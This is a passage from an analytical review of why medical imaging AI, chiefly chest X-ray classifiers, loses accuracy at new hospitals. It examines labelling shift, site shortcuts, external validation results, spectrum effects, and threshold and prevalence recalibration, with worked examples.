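| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 |
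| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The full experiment used more than 200,000 films, one per patient, with 18 labels matched across datasets using their published descriptions. Researchers trained three networks on each large dataset, averaged their outputs, and tested the averages on every dataset that had the same label.

They also recalibrated each network on each test set. They found the threshold with the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, then rescaled the scores so that this threshold became 0.5. If the best threshold was 0.8, for example, a score of 0.79 became 0.49 and counted as negative. Because this uses the test labels, each network gets its best possible threshold, so poor thresholds can't explain disagreement between models. The recalibration hardly affects AUC.

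Detection of cardiomegaly, oedema and effusion carried over best between hospitals, and detection of infiltration worst. For pneumonia, the network trained on NIH data did poorly, and networks trained on data from other hospitals did poorly on NIH films but well elsewhere. Unreliable NIH pneumonia labels would produce this pattern, though pneumonia may also have been harder to see in the NIH films.

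In tests by Cohen and colleagues, a network trained on all the datasets together beat almost all the others. To find out whether variety was the reason, they left each test hospital's data out of the training set in turn. Averaged over findings, a network trained only on the test hospital's data then did better than one trained on all the other hospitals' data, despite having fewer films. They suspect that local training mainly teaches local labelling habits, and for that reason they argue against fine-tuning on local data. But the local network had also learned from the hospital's own patients and machines, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from labelling.

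They then used kappa to compare the networks' yes-or-no outputs. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points had kappas of 0.75 to 0.86, which is about the most agreement to expect between networks from different hospitals. Agreement between networks from different hospitals did not track accuracy. Some pairs scored well but disagreed about individual films, while others agreed closely but scored badly.

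Two good models can easily disagree. Suppose each has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on 1,000 films, of which 100 show the finding, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree on 680 films, but they would agree on 615 by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.17. Cohen and colleagues found poor agreement on uncommon findings, and this is partly because chance agreement is higher when a finding is rare.

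When two models agree with each other but score badly at a test hospital, they may have learned the same definition of a finding, while the hospital's labels use a different one. But the same pattern would appear if both models missed the same faint disease, so it isn't enough to establish labelling shift.

In a final experiment, they trained one network with a separate output for each combination of dataset and finding, and pushed the outputs for the same finding to become alike. The outputs for masses, nodules, fibrosis, lung lesions and pleural thickening still differed between datasets, which suggests that the datasets use those labels differently. Infiltration and pneumonia, which were among the findings that had transferred worst, did not show this pattern.

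### Telling labelling shift from other shifts

Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, defines annotation shift as a change in p(label | true condition), the probability of a label given the patient's true condition. Castro and colleagues had defined it as a change in p(y | x), the probability of a label given the image, which can also change when a different scanner alters how the same disease looks.

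Nobody observes the true condition directly, so Ianatchkova's method combines three checks. It compares the share of positive labels at the two hospitals, trains a classifier to tell their films apart, and tests each hospital's model on the other's films to see whether it predicts too many positives or too few.

An invented example shows why all three are necessary. Disease severity at hospital A follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and A's radiologists call a film positive when severity is above 1. In each row, hospital B differs from A in only one way. Each model perfectly learns its own hospital's rule. The error columns give the share of films wrongly called positive minus the share wrongly called negative.

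| Difference at B | Positive labels, A and B | Errors of A's model at B | Errors of B's model at A | Best accuracy in telling films apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists use a cutoff of 0.5 | 16%, 31% | −15 points | +15 points | 50% (guessing) |
| Patients are sicker by 0.5 | 16%, 31% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Machine makes disease look milder by 0.5 | 16%, 16% | −9 points | +15 points | 60% |

A lower cutoff for labelling a finding and sicker patients can produce the same label counts, but of the two, only the lower cutoff makes the errors run in opposite directions. A difference in X-ray machines also has this effect, so opposite errors are evidence of a labelling shift only if the films look alike. If hospital B had both sicker patients and a lower cutoff, the films would differ and the errors would run in opposite directions, as they do when the machines differ.

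Ianatchkova tried the method on hip films from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project, because radiologists grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. Hospital A counted grade 2 and above as positive, and each version of hospital B used the same collection of films with one change. When B also counted grade 1, the classifier could not tell A's films from B's (51% accuracy), but the two models' errors went in opposite directions. The A model's net error at B was −0.02 and the B model's at A was +0.18, compared with +0.12 for the A model at A. Removing 80% of the grade 0 films at B did not have this effect. Blurring B's films let the classifier identify them perfectly, but both models' errors still went in the same direction.

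The split is small, and the experiment is easier than a real comparison between hospitals because the films came from one source and the cutoff moved by a whole grade. The method is also designed to detect a consistently stricter or looser cutoff, so it could miss a hospital whose labels are just less reliable.

Roschewitz and colleagues offer an automatic test that distinguishes prevalence shift from changes in the images. With 1,000 test images, it identified artificial prevalence shifts 95% of the time, and mixtures of prevalence and acquisition shift 77% of the time on PadChest. The test has no category for labelling shift, and comparing images can't reveal a pure labelling shift because it changes no pixels.

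The direct test is to have the same people relabel films from both hospitals, and Castro and colleagues likewise suggest re-annotating some of the data to correct the shift. But new readers have their own cutoffs. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a panel regraded 50 knee films from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, 25 with an original grade of 0 and 25 with grade 2 or above. The panel moved 23 films to grade 1, which means doubtful, and five from grade 0 to grade 2 or above. It graded 21 of the 27 films that weren't doubtful as osteoarthritis, so the apparent prevalence rose from 50% to 78%. The panel graded higher on average, and the study can't show whether the original graders had missed disease or the panel had a lower threshold for calling it.

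### Labels or site clues

Cohen and colleagues attribute poor transfer more to labels than to images. They reason that a change in the images should have hurt every finding, but more than half transferred well. This supports their view but doesn't settle it, because findings differ in how much they depend on image quality. An enlarged heart or a large effusion is still visible on a blurred film, while a faint infiltrate may not be. Differences in severity could also affect only some findings.

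The shortcut studies have more direct evidence for their claim, because the networks' results changed when Zech and colleagues altered the training data and when DeGrave and colleagues edited individual films. Rafferty and Rajan's classifier identified the source dataset almost perfectly, but this shows only that the images contain that information. None of these experiments measures how much of the drop in performance at a new hospital comes from labels.

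The two explanations also apply to different training set-ups. A network trained at a single hospital can't use the hospital as a clue, because every X-ray comes from there, but it can use clues that vary within the hospital, such as chest drains. Cohen and colleagues trained most of their networks on data from a single hospital, while Zech and colleagues found the clearest shortcut in networks trained on data from two.

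When data from several hospitals are pooled, the two problems can reinforce each other. For example, Mount Sinai's looser pneumonia labels made the hospital a more useful clue for predicting which X-rays were labeled as pneumonia.

Fytas and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of labels, because they kept the films and the models fixed. Averaged over the models, the AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. That gap is about as large as the fall from 0.750 to 0.695 when Zech and colleagues tested their NIH network on Mount Sinai films. Changing the labels alone can therefore lower the AUC by that much, though this doesn't prove that labels caused the fall at Mount Sinai, where the patients and machines also differed. Switching from report labels to image labels may also be a bigger change than moving between two hospitals that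 both use reports.

Changing the labels also affected which models looked best. For effusion, the models ranked in almost the same order under both sets of labels (a rank correlation of about 0.96, where 1 means the same order). For atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among models trained on images and reports together and then trained further on Cambridge films.

CT offers a reference that doesn't depend on how a hospital's radiologists word their X-ray reports. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, radiologists confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT, then looked for them on the matching X-rays and found 1,981 (55%). The study's sensitivity figures cover only the visible ones, so a tool that found 80% of those and none of the rest would have found 44% of the abnormalities confirmed on CT.

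*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* uses a similar rule for 940 patients in two countries, but excludes in advance nodules under 6 mm, traces of pleural fluid and very small areas of collapse. Both studies still depend on radiologists to decide what is visible on an X-ray, so two hospitals that use CT as the reference could set different cutoffs for visibility. CT also doesn't establish whether a patient has pneumonia, because consolidation can be infection, fluid or blood.

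## How much accuracy is lost at a new hospital

An external test usually combines the effects of new patients, machines and labels into a single drop in AUC. Published drops range from almost nothing to enough to reduce a model to chance. Part of that variation comes from how researchers set up their tests.

### What systematic reviews found

The review *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 deep-learning studies published between 2015 and 2019, and only 77 of them (14%) included an external test.

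Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that had been tested on external data. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, report that 81% of these did worse on external data and that nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC. More than half therefore had a smaller loss, and about one in five held steady or improved. If a new hospital made no difference, about 43 of the 86 would have done worse by chance, compared with the roughly 70 that did.

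Suleman and colleagues searched for studies published between 2022 and mid-2025 that reported both an internal and an external test. Their review included six, all of CT or MRI scans.

| Scan and task | Internal AUC | External AUC | Internal specificity | External specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, COVID-19 or influenza | 0.91 | 0.90 | 87% | 91% |
| Prostate MRI, cancer | 0.95 | 0.91 | 68% | 67% |
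| Brain MRI, multiple sclerosis | 0.95 | 0.93 | not given | not given |
| MRI of the nasopharynx | 0.92 | 0.88 | 91% | 93% |
| Whole-body CT, cancer in bone | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Neck CT, fractures | not given | not given | 94% | 70% |

Suleman and colleagues report a median drop in AUC of about 0.03, based on the four studies that give both internal and external AUC. They also conclude that specificity tends to fall more than sensitivity, but only the fracture study shows a large fall in specificity. Its researchers tested the model on 100 older injured patients, 50 of whom had no fracture, so the drop in specificity from 94% to 70% amounts to about 12 extra false alarms. Specificity rose in two of the other three studies.

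### Two studies that disagree about the same hospitals

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of the four large chest X-ray collections and tested all 28 networks on all four. They used only PA films and six labels: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, enlarged heart, pleural effusion and lung cancer. Each network's AUC is averaged over the six labels, and the table gives the median across the seven designs.

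| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Of the 84 external results, 31 were below 0.55, which is close to guessing. Another 15 were above 0.80, and all 15 came from models either trained or tested on PadChest.

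Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the loss depends more on the pair of datasets than on the network's design. That holds for most pairs, but some of their results differ widely between similar networks. The 50-layer and 101-layer versions of one design, both trained on CheXpert, scored 0.83 and 0.82 on CheXpert but 0.59 and 0.88 on PadChest. Both were trained and tested on the same X-rays, so the difference between hospitals can't fully explain the 50-layer network's drop. Each design had only one training run, from one random starting point, and another run might have given a quite different external score.

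A classifier trained to name the collection that a film came from recognised at least 99.9% of the films from three of the collections and 90% of those from CheXpert. If obvious site signatures caused the losses in accuracy, CheXpert should have been the easiest collection to transfer to, but it was the hardest.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 for each label, and agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels. For pneumothorax, agreement was between 20% and 40%. In 64 of the 70 disputed CheXpert films, the original report supported the radiologists, so the labelling software had misread it. Such errors lower every score, including those on films from the hospital where the model was trained. They can't explain why a network trained on MIMIC-CXR would do no better than chance on CheXpert, because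 the same software labelled both.

Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues found a much smaller loss on two of the same transfers in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025). They were studying whether DINOv3, a family of networks that Meta pretrained on unlabeled everyday photographs, is a good starting point for reading chest X-rays. They trained five networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. With images of 512 by 512 pixels, the AUC fell by only 0.009 to 0.027.

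The baseline for that drop is unclear. According to the methods section, the internal test used MIMIC-CXR films, but the results list two internal AUCs for the best network, 0.793 beside the ChestX-ray14 result and 0.833 beside the CheXpert one. A network has only one average AUC on one test set with one set of labels, so at least one of these figures must come from something else, perhaps a network trained on the target hospital's own films. The same design scored 0.827 on MIMIC-CXR in the paper's main experiment, which used ten labels instead of seven. Measured from that score, the drops would be 0.044 and 0.020, which are still small.

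| | Rafferty and Rajan | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR films for training | about 28,700 | 153,255 |
| Views | PA only | AP and PA |
| Labels | six, including lung cancer | seven, without lung cancer |
| Handling of rare labels | discarded some films with common labels | gave rare labels more weight |
| Pretraining | none mentioned | everyday photographs |
| AUC on CheXpert | 0.498 to 0.582 | 0.785 to 0.807 |
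| AUC on ChestX-ray14 | 0.475 to 0.741 | 0.759 to 0.783 |

The number of training films can't be the whole explanation. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven networks on even fewer films, about 16,700 from PadChest, and all seven scored between 0.81 and 0.83 on ChestX-ray14.

Using only PA films removes one difference between hospitals, so it should have made transfer easier. But about 85% of Stanford's frontal films are AP, so a PA-only set leaves out most of Stanford's patients and keeps the ones who could stand.

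The labels also differ between datasets, and the lung cancer label is doubtful. Rafferty and Rajan counted any mass or nodule as lung cancer in ChestX-ray14, but used "lung lesion" for the two collections labelled by the CheXpert software. Lung cancer is only one of six labels, though, so if its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.50 and the others stayed the same, the average would drop by 0.06, whereas the actual drop was more than 0.35.

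Rafferty and Rajan discarded films using one-sided selection, which removes films with common labels that are redundant or closely resemble films with rarer labels. They did this before splitting off the test films, so the internal tests lost some of their hardest comparisons, which could have inflated the internal scores. The external test sets went through the same step, though, so it does little to explain scores near 0.5.

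Pretraining may matter more. A network that starts from random weights and trains on fewer than 30,000 films can learn to rely on brightness or texture specific to one collection. Avoiding this doesn't require the newest kind of pretraining, because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found small drops in accuracy even with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also rescaled the brightness and evened out the contrast of every film in the same way, which probably removed some of the differences between hospitals' films.

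None of this fully explains an average AUC of 0.50. That is no better than chance, even though two of the six labels were pleural effusion and enlarged heart, which Cohen and colleagues had found to transfer well between these same hospitals. A technical mismatch, such as a different brightness range in one set of files, could produce such a result, but neither paper has evidence for or against this. Running one team's networks on the other team's files would show whether the networks or the files are responsible.

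Until somebody does that, the small drops seem to me the better estimate of how much accuracy a carefully trained network loses between these hospitals, because they agree with the reviews and the earlier experiments.

### A system tested at 13 hospitals

Tests on public collections cover the same few hospitals each time. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system, Inspectra CXR, more widely. The team developed it on 874,858 films from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, 19,871 of which they held out as an internal test set. They then tested it on 5,992 films from 13 hospitals across Thailand. Radiologists had checked the labels in both test sets. The mean AUC over nine conditions fell from 0.994 on the internal set to 0.970 on the 13-hospital set.

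| Condition | Internal AUC | External AUC | Internal sensitivity | External sensitivity | External cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.991 | 0.936 | 92% | 75% | 321 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.983 | 0.945 | 91% | 85% | 1,080 |
| Lung opacity | 0.991 | 0.960 | 90% | 87% | 763 |
| Atelectasis | 0.998 | 0.983 | 91% | 67% | 118 |
| Pleural effusion | 1.000 | 0.993 | 98% | 91% | 335 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.986 | 0.992 | 94% | 89% | 47 |

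A drop of 0.024 is close in size to the 0.03 in the review of CT and MRI studies, but it is a more serious loss because the starting score was almost perfect. The share of sick-and-well pairs that the system put in the wrong order rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3.0%. In the bell-curve model of scores, the distance between the average scores of sick and well patients shrank from 3.6 standard deviations to 2.7. A drop of the same size from 0.80 would shrink that distance only from 1.19 to 1.07.

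Sensitivity fell more than AUC, from 92.4% to 82.2% on average, so the share of missed findings more than doubled. Specificity fell from 98.6% to 95.9%. The operating thresholds came from Siriraj's films, and they can be unsuitable for a new hospital even when the model still ranks patients well.

These results probably reflect favourable conditions. The developers excluded portable films, children and poor-quality images from the development data, so the system could score much lower on ward patients. They also pooled the results from the 13 hospitals, so the system could have done badly at one of them despite the overall figure of 0.970. Three of the six authors work for Perceptra, the company behind the system.

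The patients also differed. Tuberculosis appeared in 18% of the external films and 10% of the internal ones, while an enlarged heart appeared in 13% of the external films and 25% of the internal ones. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a harder mix of patients.

### Commercial tools at hospitals that did not supply their training data

A hospital considering a tool would want to know how much accuracy the tool will lose there. Most tests of commercial tools can't measure this loss, because the researchers have the tool's score at a new hospital but no score on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data.

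Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues (2025) tested TRIA, an AI system that sorts normal films from abnormal ones, at a large teaching hospital in São Paulo (*External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*). The company NeuralMed had trained it on 275,399 films from other sources. On 1,045 films, TRIA's best version had an AUC of 0.927.

NeuralMed paid for the study and employs several of its authors, although the subtitle describes the study as independent. The choice of films also favoured a high score. The team took 568 films with a normal report and 477 whose report contained a word such as "pneumonia", "effusion" or "mass". It left out abnormal films that might have been harder to classify because their reports had none of these words. The team also tested four ways of combining the system's outputs and chose the best on the same films that it used to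 report accuracy. The system's general abnormality score alone had an AUC of 0.911.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* describes a test of ChestEye, the program from the Catalan primary-care study, at São Paulo's hospital for state employees. The researchers compared its results with thoracic radiologists' reports on films from June to August 2024. They excluded technically inadequate images, which the program would receive in daily use.

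When two tools are tested on the same films, differences between patients can't explain a difference between the tools. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two companies' tools on 1,707 films from a referral centre. One was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and pleural effusions, and the other was more specific. This might only reflect where each company had set its threshold, since two tools with identical AUCs can differ in this way.

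### When the external score is higher

Some models perform better on external data than in internal tests. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes LuAna, a set of three models for Brazil's public health service. The developers trained them on public datasets and on films from several Brazilian centres. Every reported AUC was higher on 1,092 external films than in the internal test. The AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.92 for consolidation, from 0.84 to 0.95 for enlarged heart, and from 0.82 to 0.89 for distinguishing normal from abnormal films.

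The last of these gains, a 0.07 rise in AUC for the model that separates normal from abnormal films, may not be real, because the model's sensitivity (0.82) and specificity (0.84) are the same in both tests. An AUC calculated from yes-or-no outputs is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.83 here. The developers may have calculated the internal AUC this way and the external one from the full range of scores. The tuberculosis model's internal AUC also fits this explanation. The improvement for consolidation is more convincing, because sensitivity rose from 0.84 to 0.95 and specificity from 0.57 to 0.70.

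Better labels can raise an external score without any change in the model. Suppose a share α of the films labelled positive are really negative, a share β of those labelled negative are really positive, and the errors are random. Then:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − α − β)

With a true AUC of 0.90, α = 30% and β = 2%, the measured AUC is 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.68 = 0.77. The same model will score 0.90 at a hospital where radiologists have carefully checked every label. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the effect, because real labelling errors are not random but more common on faint or doubtful films.

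CheXNet's published AUC for pneumonia was 0.768, measured against ChestX-ray14's software labels. When Rudolph and colleagues tested a public version of the network on films from their emergency unit in Munich, with labels from three senior radiologists, it scored 0.876. The cleaner labels may have raised the score, and so may a trainee's preselection of the films. An external score that matches the internal one doesn't prove that no accuracy was lost, because cleaner labels or easier patients can hide a real loss.

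### Separating harder patients from a worse model

A model can lose AUC at a new hospital even if it reads every film as well as before, because of the spectrum effect. In *External validity of risk models*, Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) proposed a way to estimate how much of a loss comes from this effect, for models that predict a patient's risk from facts such as age and test results. They compare the model's actual AUC at the new hospital with the AUC it would have there if all its predicted risks were correct.

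The calculation needs only the predicted risks. If patient i has a predicted risk pᵢ and patient j a predicted risk pⱼ, the chance that i is sick and j is well is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), provided that the predictions are right. Summing over all ordered pairs of patients gives:

expected AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

Here cᵢⱼ is 1 if pᵢ is larger than pⱼ, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if pᵢ is smaller.

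Suppose a model gives each patient a pneumonia risk of 5%, 30% or 80%, and these risks are correct at its home hospital. Both hospitals have 1,000 patients, but the new one has far more doubtful cases.

| Predicted risk | Patients at home | Patients at the new hospital | Expected pneumonias at the new hospital | Actual pneumonias at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
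| 30% | 200 | 600 | 180 | 190 |
| 80% | 200 | 200 | 160 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 350 | 350 |

At the home hospital, 250 patients have pneumonia and 750 do not, and the AUC is 0.87. At the new hospital, 350 have pneumonia and 650 do not, which makes 227,500 pairs of a sick and a well patient. With the expected numbers, the model ranks 131,800 of these pairs correctly and ties on 83,900. Counting each tie as half, the expected AUC is (131,800 + 41,950) / 227,500 = 0.76. With the actual numbers, the model ranks 116,800 pairs correctly and ties on 89,900, so the AUC is 0.71.

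Performance falls from 0.87 to 0.71, a loss of 0.16. Of this, 0.11 comes from the patients, because more of them have a middling risk and are hard to rank. The other 0.05 comes from deterioration of the model. Attributing the whole drop to the model would overstate its deterioration by a factor of about three.

This method is weaker for images than for inputs such as age, because a different machine can change the image and therefore the predicted risk. If the new hospital had exactly the same patients as the home hospital, but its machine made 400 of the 600 low-risk films look doubtful, the model might give those films a risk of 30% instead of 5%. The number of patients at each predicted risk would then match the table, and the expected AUC would again be 0.76, while the actual AUC would be 0.82. Anyone relying on the benchmark would attribute the whole drop from 0.87 to the patients, although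 the machine caused all of it.

The warning sign would be in the middle group, where the model predicts 180 cases of pneumonia but only 80 patients have it. Researchers should therefore compare predicted and actual cases in each group before they trust the benchmark. They should also check that the model's predicted risks are accurate at the hospital where it was trained, because neural networks often give risks that are too extreme, which makes the expected AUC too high.

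Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, add a separate measure of how different the patients are. They fit a simple model to predict which hospital each patient came from, using the patients' characteristics and outcomes. If the model can't tell, the external test shows only that the result is repeatable in similar people. With X-rays, the characteristics would have to come from patient records, because a classifier trained on the films, like Rafferty and Rajan's, can identify the hospital from the image processing and may reveal nothing about the patients.

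Their figures allow a crude check of the effect of age. On ChestX-ray14, the network design with the highest internal score had an AUC of 0.85 for patients under 40, 0.94 for those aged 40 to 64 and 0.61 for those 65 and over. Films of patients 65 and over made up 12% of ChestX-ray14 and 63% of PadChest. Weighting the three AUCs by ChestX-ray14's age mix gives an average of 0.87, and weighting them by PadChest's gives 0.73. The network's actual AUC on PadChest was 0.72.

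The match is probably partly luck. An overall AUC is not an average of the AUCs for each age group, and the actual AUC on ChestX-ray14 was 0.92. The test set had only about 370 older patients, perhaps seven of them with pneumonia. Another model design trained on the same films scored 0.90 on PadChest, so an older population does not necessarily cause a large loss.

If a network trained at the new hospital also scores poorly there, the films or labels are probably hard for any model. The Mount Sinai network of Zech and colleagues lost 0.085 at the NIH, but a network trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 there, so 0.033 of the loss came from training elsewhere. Rafferty and Rajan's PadChest networks fell from 0.94 to 0.81 on ChestX-ray14, where networks trained on that dataset scored 0.91, so most of the loss, about 0.10 of the 0.13, came from training elsewhere. Both estimates may be too high,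 because a local network also learns its hospital's labelling habits and shortcuts.

Researchers can also judge a model by comparing it with doctors, who read the same films but did not learn from the model's training data. Rudolph and colleagues did this with CheXNet in Munich.

| Patients and finding | Published AUC of the network | Network in Munich | Human readers in Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
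| Emergency, pneumothorax | 0.889 | 0.719 | 0.964 |
| Emergency, pleural effusion | 0.864 | 0.897 | 0.965 |
| Emergency, pneumonia | 0.768 | 0.876 | 0.939 |
| Critically ill, pleural effusion | 0.864 | 0.762 | 0.710 |
| Critically ill, pneumonia | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.782 |

Radiology residents found almost every pneumothorax on the emergency films, so the films were not especially hard. The network's fall from 0.889 to 0.719 therefore points to a fault in the network, which had come to rely on chest drains as a clue. None of those films showed one. For effusions in critically ill patients, the network's score fell by about 0.10, but the radiologist did no better. That drop is more likely due to the films, which were taken with the patients lying down, or to the stricter reference, CT.

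## What happens to thresholds and predicted risks at a new hospital

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Doctors act on an alarm or a predicted risk, and both can mislead them at a new hospital even if the model ranks patients there as well as it did at the original hospital.

### The same alarm at two hospitals

In the data that Zech and colleagues collected, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of the NIH's had a pneumonia label. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% at both hospitals. It would give these results for every 1,000 films:

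| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Films with pneumonia | 342 | 12 |
| Correct alarms | 308 | 11 |
| False alarms | 66 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 10% |
| Pneumonia among films without an alarm | 5% | 0.1% |

Most patients the model flags at Mount Sinai have pneumonia, while nine in ten of those it flags at the NIH do not. A negative result is also less reassuring at Mount Sinai, where one in 20 patients the model clears has pneumonia.

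### Correcting a predicted risk for prevalence

Bayes' rule splits the odds of disease, given an image, into two factors:

odds given the image = [p(image | disease) / p(image | no disease)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the prevalence. The first factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often such an image occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. In a pure prevalence shift it is the same at both hospitals, so only the second factor, the prior odds, changes:

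new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

The prior odds of pneumonia are 0.342 / 0.658 = 0.520 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 / 0.988 = 0.0121 at the NIH, so the NIH odds are 0.0234 times those at Mount Sinai. If a model trained at Mount Sinai gives a film a 60% risk of pneumonia, the odds are 1.5. Adjusting for the NIH's prior odds gives 1.5 × 0.0234 = 0.035, a risk of 3.4%.

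The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same. But if doctors want a CT scan for anyone whose risk is above 10%, the threshold on the uncorrected model's predictions has to rise to 83% for NIH patients.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) finds, across 30 medical image classification tasks, that a change in prevalence worsens calibration, makes the old decision rule a poor choice and distorts some common accuracy scores. One of these is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises a two-by-two table of results. For a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it is 0.70 when half the patients have the disease and 0.56 when a tenth do. The paper proposes estimating the new prevalence and using it to recalibrate the predictions, reset the decision rule and choose the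 accuracy measure.

### When the correction fails

The correction works only if the disease looks the same at both hospitals. In the bell-curve example from earlier, healthy people score 0 on average, patients with early pneumonia 1 and patients with advanced pneumonia 2. Suppose prevalence is 10% at both hospitals, but every case at the training hospital is advanced and every case at the new one is early. The prior odds are equal, so the correction changes nothing, yet the risks are wrong:

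| Score | Risk learned at the training hospital | True risk at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 23% |
| 2.5 | 69% | 45% |

The model is too confident at both ends, and no single multiplier can raise the low risks while lowering the high ones.

A labelling shift can make the correction harmful. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia at both hospitals, but the new hospital's labelling software misses two-thirds of the cases at random, so only 3.3% of patients get the label. Someone who took 3.3% as the prevalence would correct a 60% risk down to 32%, although the patient is as likely to have pneumonia as before. The corrected figure is also wrong as the chance of getting the label, which is a third of 60%, or 20%.

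The 3.4% above has both weaknesses. Mount Sinai's labels were looser than the NIH's and its patients were sicker, so the real risk for a similar film at the NIH could be quite different. The networks in that study were poorly calibrated between hospitals.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

A new hospital often has thousands of unlabelled X-rays. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses expectation-maximisation to estimate the new prevalence from the model's own predictions. The method starts with the training prevalence, then takes the average predicted risk over the new X-rays as a new estimate. It corrects every risk to match that estimate, averages again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

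The model from the first section's table has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of the patients in its training data had pneumonia. If it gave each flagged patient a 47% risk and every other patient a 2.4% risk, those risks would be correct at that prevalence. At a hospital where 1% of patients have pneumonia, the model would flag 107 of every 1,000 patients if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The average predicted risk there would be 7.2%, which serves as a first estimate of prevalence. Adjusting the risks to each new estimate and averaging them again gives 5.6%, then 4.6%, and the estimates eventually settle at 1%.

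Other methods start from a table of the model's right and wrong answers on labelled data. With a yes-or-no model, the calculation takes one line:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 1%

The formula's estimate is also sensitive to changes in the false-positive rate. If the new hospital's machine raises that rate from 10% to 13%, the model flags 13.7% of patients and the estimate becomes 5.2%, five times the true prevalence. Even without such a shift, random variation gives the estimate a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 films, which is more than the prevalence itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.14 points takes about 100,000 films.

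### One default threshold at four hospitals

Many hospitals can't correct predicted risks because their software gives only a yes or a no. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested one such program, hChestXR from the Istanbul company HeviAI, at three teaching hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The program looks for seven findings and raises an alarm when its internal score for one of them reaches 0.50. The researchers used that threshold at all four hospitals.

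For consolidation, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 86% across the hospitals, specificity from 73% to 92% and positive predictive value from 7% to 72%. Consolidation was visible in only 14 of the 299 patients (4.7%) at Acibadem Maslak Hospital in Istanbul, compared with 22% to 28% at each of the others. The study reports these ranges without matching them to hospitals, but only Maslak had few enough cases for a positive predictive value as low as 7%. The counts imply that the program found 6 of Maslak's 14 consolidations and raised between 74 and 78 false alarms there, more than half of its false alarms for consolidation across all the hospitals.

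At the other three hospitals combined, the program found 127 of 158 consolidations, and about 66% of its alarms were correct. Consolidation is much rarer at Maslak, so with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 23% of alarms there would have been correct. The actual figure was 7% because the program was also less accurate there.

A different threshold could not have fixed both problems at Maslak, where the model missed more disease and raised more false alarms. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more disease, and lowering it would have done the opposite. The cause may be the patients, the X-ray machine or the reference labels, which each hospital's own radiologists assigned. Chance may also have contributed to the difference in sensitivity between hospitals, which was not significant with only 14 cases at Maslak (P = 0.25). The difference in specificity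 was significant.

### Tuberculosis thresholds in different places

Tuberculosis programmes use software to decide who needs a laboratory test. The software scores each chest X-ray from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and people who score above the threshold provide sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). Because laboratories then confirm or rule out the disease, researchers can compare thresholds without relying on radiologists' labels.

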